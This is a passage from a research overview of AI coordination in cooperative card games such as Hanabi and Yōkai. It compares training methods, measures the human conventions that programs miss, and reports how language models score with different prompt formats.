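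The main experiments used two players and nine cards in three colours. The programs could still see the colours of all the cards they had already looked at, so the experiments could test coordination separately from memory.

| Method | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Early endings that won, self-play | Early endings that won, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play training | 7.5 | 1.6 | 92% | 50% |
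| High-entropy training | 7.5 | 4.1 | 99% | 69% |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 93% | 83% |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 89% | 78% |

Every method did worse with partners from other training runs. Five people who played 25 games without the memory aid averaged 5.7 points, though this is a very small sample.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues conclude that the methods rank in the reverse order from Hanabi, where high-entropy training does best and Other-Play worst. The evidence for this is mixed, because Other-Play leads off-belief learning by about six standard errors but leads high-entropy training by less than one.

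High-entropy training also has problems in other games. In three-player Yōkai, the programs learned to end the game immediately and won about 4% of the time. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) found that in a card-alignment game, self-play remained better than cross-play at every level of randomness tested. In a version of Overcooked, cross-play matched self-play only after the extra randomness made self-play much worse.

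Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained simple linear models to read the card colours from the programs' internal memories. The accuracy fell in cross-play, so the programs seem to have tracked the cards less accurately when the partner was unfamiliar. The study did not test search, but a search that used beliefs learned in the same way would probably have the same problem. It couldn't rely on the literal content of hints instead, because a hint in Yōkai may be false.

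### Measuring the conventions that people use

Scores with different partners show that conventions matter, but not what a searching program would need to know about them. Two studies from 2026 address this. Fukushima and colleagues, who compared the literal chance that plays would fail with how often they did fail, call the difference the convention gap. They prove that it tends to zero over many games if three conditions hold:

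- The shuffle is fair.
- The partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content.
- The player uses only what they have seen and heard in the game.

The gap was 26.2 percentage points in the 425 games between people and 16.4 points for people who played with rule-based programs. In 4,900 simulated games between rule-based programs, it was −0.6 points, mainly because those programs usually played cards that were certain to succeed, so that figure doesn't show that their hints were uninformative.

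On turns when people played a card, the card they chose failed 5.3% of the time, while the card in their hand with the lowest literal chance of failure would have failed 15.6% of the time. A face-value searcher could have given a hint or discarded on some of those turns instead, but it would have missed many good plays.

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) examined which situations produce the gap. It used the same 425 games, the 1,858 two-player games from the coordination challenge, and games played by off-belief learning programs at five levels, with 1,000 games for most conditions. Among the programs, the gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. In the challenge's human games it was 27.6 points. The pattern across situations was almost the same in both human collections.

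In 11 of the 21 kinds of situation the study compared, the human gap was larger than the program's gap at every level. In the other ten, the average distance between the human gap and the program's gap fell from 15.9 points at level 1 to 4.1 at level 2, and level 5 was not significantly closer. A level-2 policy may therefore be a reasonable starting point for a searcher's partner model in those ten. But policies with similar gaps can still use different conventions. In the example with Ann and Ben, both policies convey useful information about the rightmost card, but they clash.

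People differ most from the programs when a hint about one card is a signal to play another. In the 425 human games, 2.6% of plays followed a colour hint of this kind, with a gap of 61 points, compared with 0.3% and 14 points for level 5. Together with similar rank hints, these rare plays account for roughly half the overall difference between people and level 5. A partner model based on off-belief learning would probably miss such signals, which include some finesses.

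Conventions can also replace one another. Fukushima and Puphal prevented the programs from making plays in several high-gap situations. The losses from blocking each situation separately added up to 0.77 points, while blocking them all together lowered the score by 1.84. When one signal was unavailable, the programs could often make the play in another situation. A searcher that fails to understand one convention may therefore lose few points, but one that fails to understand several could lose much more than the sum of the separate losses.

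Both human collections come from hanab.live, so these results may not apply to casual players. A researcher could use the same method to check a searcher's partner model before any live games. If the model predicts that 20% of a set of human plays will fail and only 5% do, the model does not account for some of the information in the partners' choices.

### Language models as Hanabi players

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people communicate, which might help them play with unfamiliar partners. Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 models in teams of two to five, with ten games for each team size. Models trained to reason at length generally averaged more than 13 points and the others less than 10, counting points scored in lost games.

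The researchers compared three ways of presenting the game:

- **Watson** gives the model the current position and what hints have directly told each player about their cards.
- **Sherlock** adds a list of the colours and ranks each card could still have, general strategy advice, and instructions to calculate probabilities step by step.
- **Mycroft** makes the model work out such deductions itself and write them down for its next turn.

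Sherlock raised the average scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini by about 2.7 points, but o4-mini gained only 0.6. Most models without extended reasoning got worse, including Claude Sonnet 3.7, which lost 4.1 points. With Mycroft, the best models could track the game themselves, but not reliably.

It is unclear how much the supplied deductions contributed to Sherlock's gains. In a separate test, Grok-3-mini played the same five-player deck ten times with each of several prompts. It averaged 14.5 points with an earlier benchmark's prompt, which included the deductions, and 15.4 when the deductions were removed. It averaged 16.1 with Sherlock, which included the deductions but also advice and instructions to use them. With ten runs per prompt on one deck, these differences could easily be due to chance.

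Mixed teams of language models scored between the self-play averages of their weaker and stronger members. SAD's score, by contrast, collapses with a partner from another training run. The models may share conventions learned from human text, or they may simply rely on the literal content of hints, which off-belief learning shows is enough for good cross-play.

Describing the partner's conventions in words can also help a language model. In the coordination challenge, giving DeepSeek-R1 a description of the H-Group's system raised its two-player average from 5.43 to 9.91 but hardly changed its three-player average. A search program can't use such a description directly, because its rollouts require a policy it can run.

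*LLM-Hanabi* (2025) has models reason explicitly about beliefs. A model must explain why its partner gave a hint and, before giving one itself, predict how the partner will interpret it. A search handles the same two tasks with its belief update and its rollouts, but it draws hands in proportion to their probabilities, simulates each option thousands of times and averages the results. If its partner model is right, more samples bring its estimates closer to the true values. Written reasoning usually covers only a few possible hands, and nothing ensures that they are weighted correctly or that longer reasoning is more accurate.

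Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, make a similar criticism of language models that act on a growing text record. Two records can imply the same probabilities but lead a model to different actions because their wording differs. They calculate the probabilities in a separate program and give the model only the result. This improved scores and consistency in two single-agent problems, including one where the agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors.

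The separate program needs a model of how the hidden state produces each observation. In Hanabi, this would include the partner's policy, so a program with the wrong policy would calculate the wrong belief even if its arithmetic were exact. A language model could perhaps supply the policy by predicting how a person would act with each possible hand, but running it for thousands of hands on every turn would take a lot of computation.

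The models in these Hanabi studies date from 2025 or earlier, and there seem to be no published Hanabi scores for the strongest models of late 2026. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026) tests people, language models and computer-use agents on a different game, The Mind, in which two players must play their hidden number cards in ascending order without taking turns or communicating. The longer a partner waits, the higher their lowest card is likely to be, but how much higher depends on the partner's strategy. The study therefore pairs each player with artificial partners that reason in different ways.
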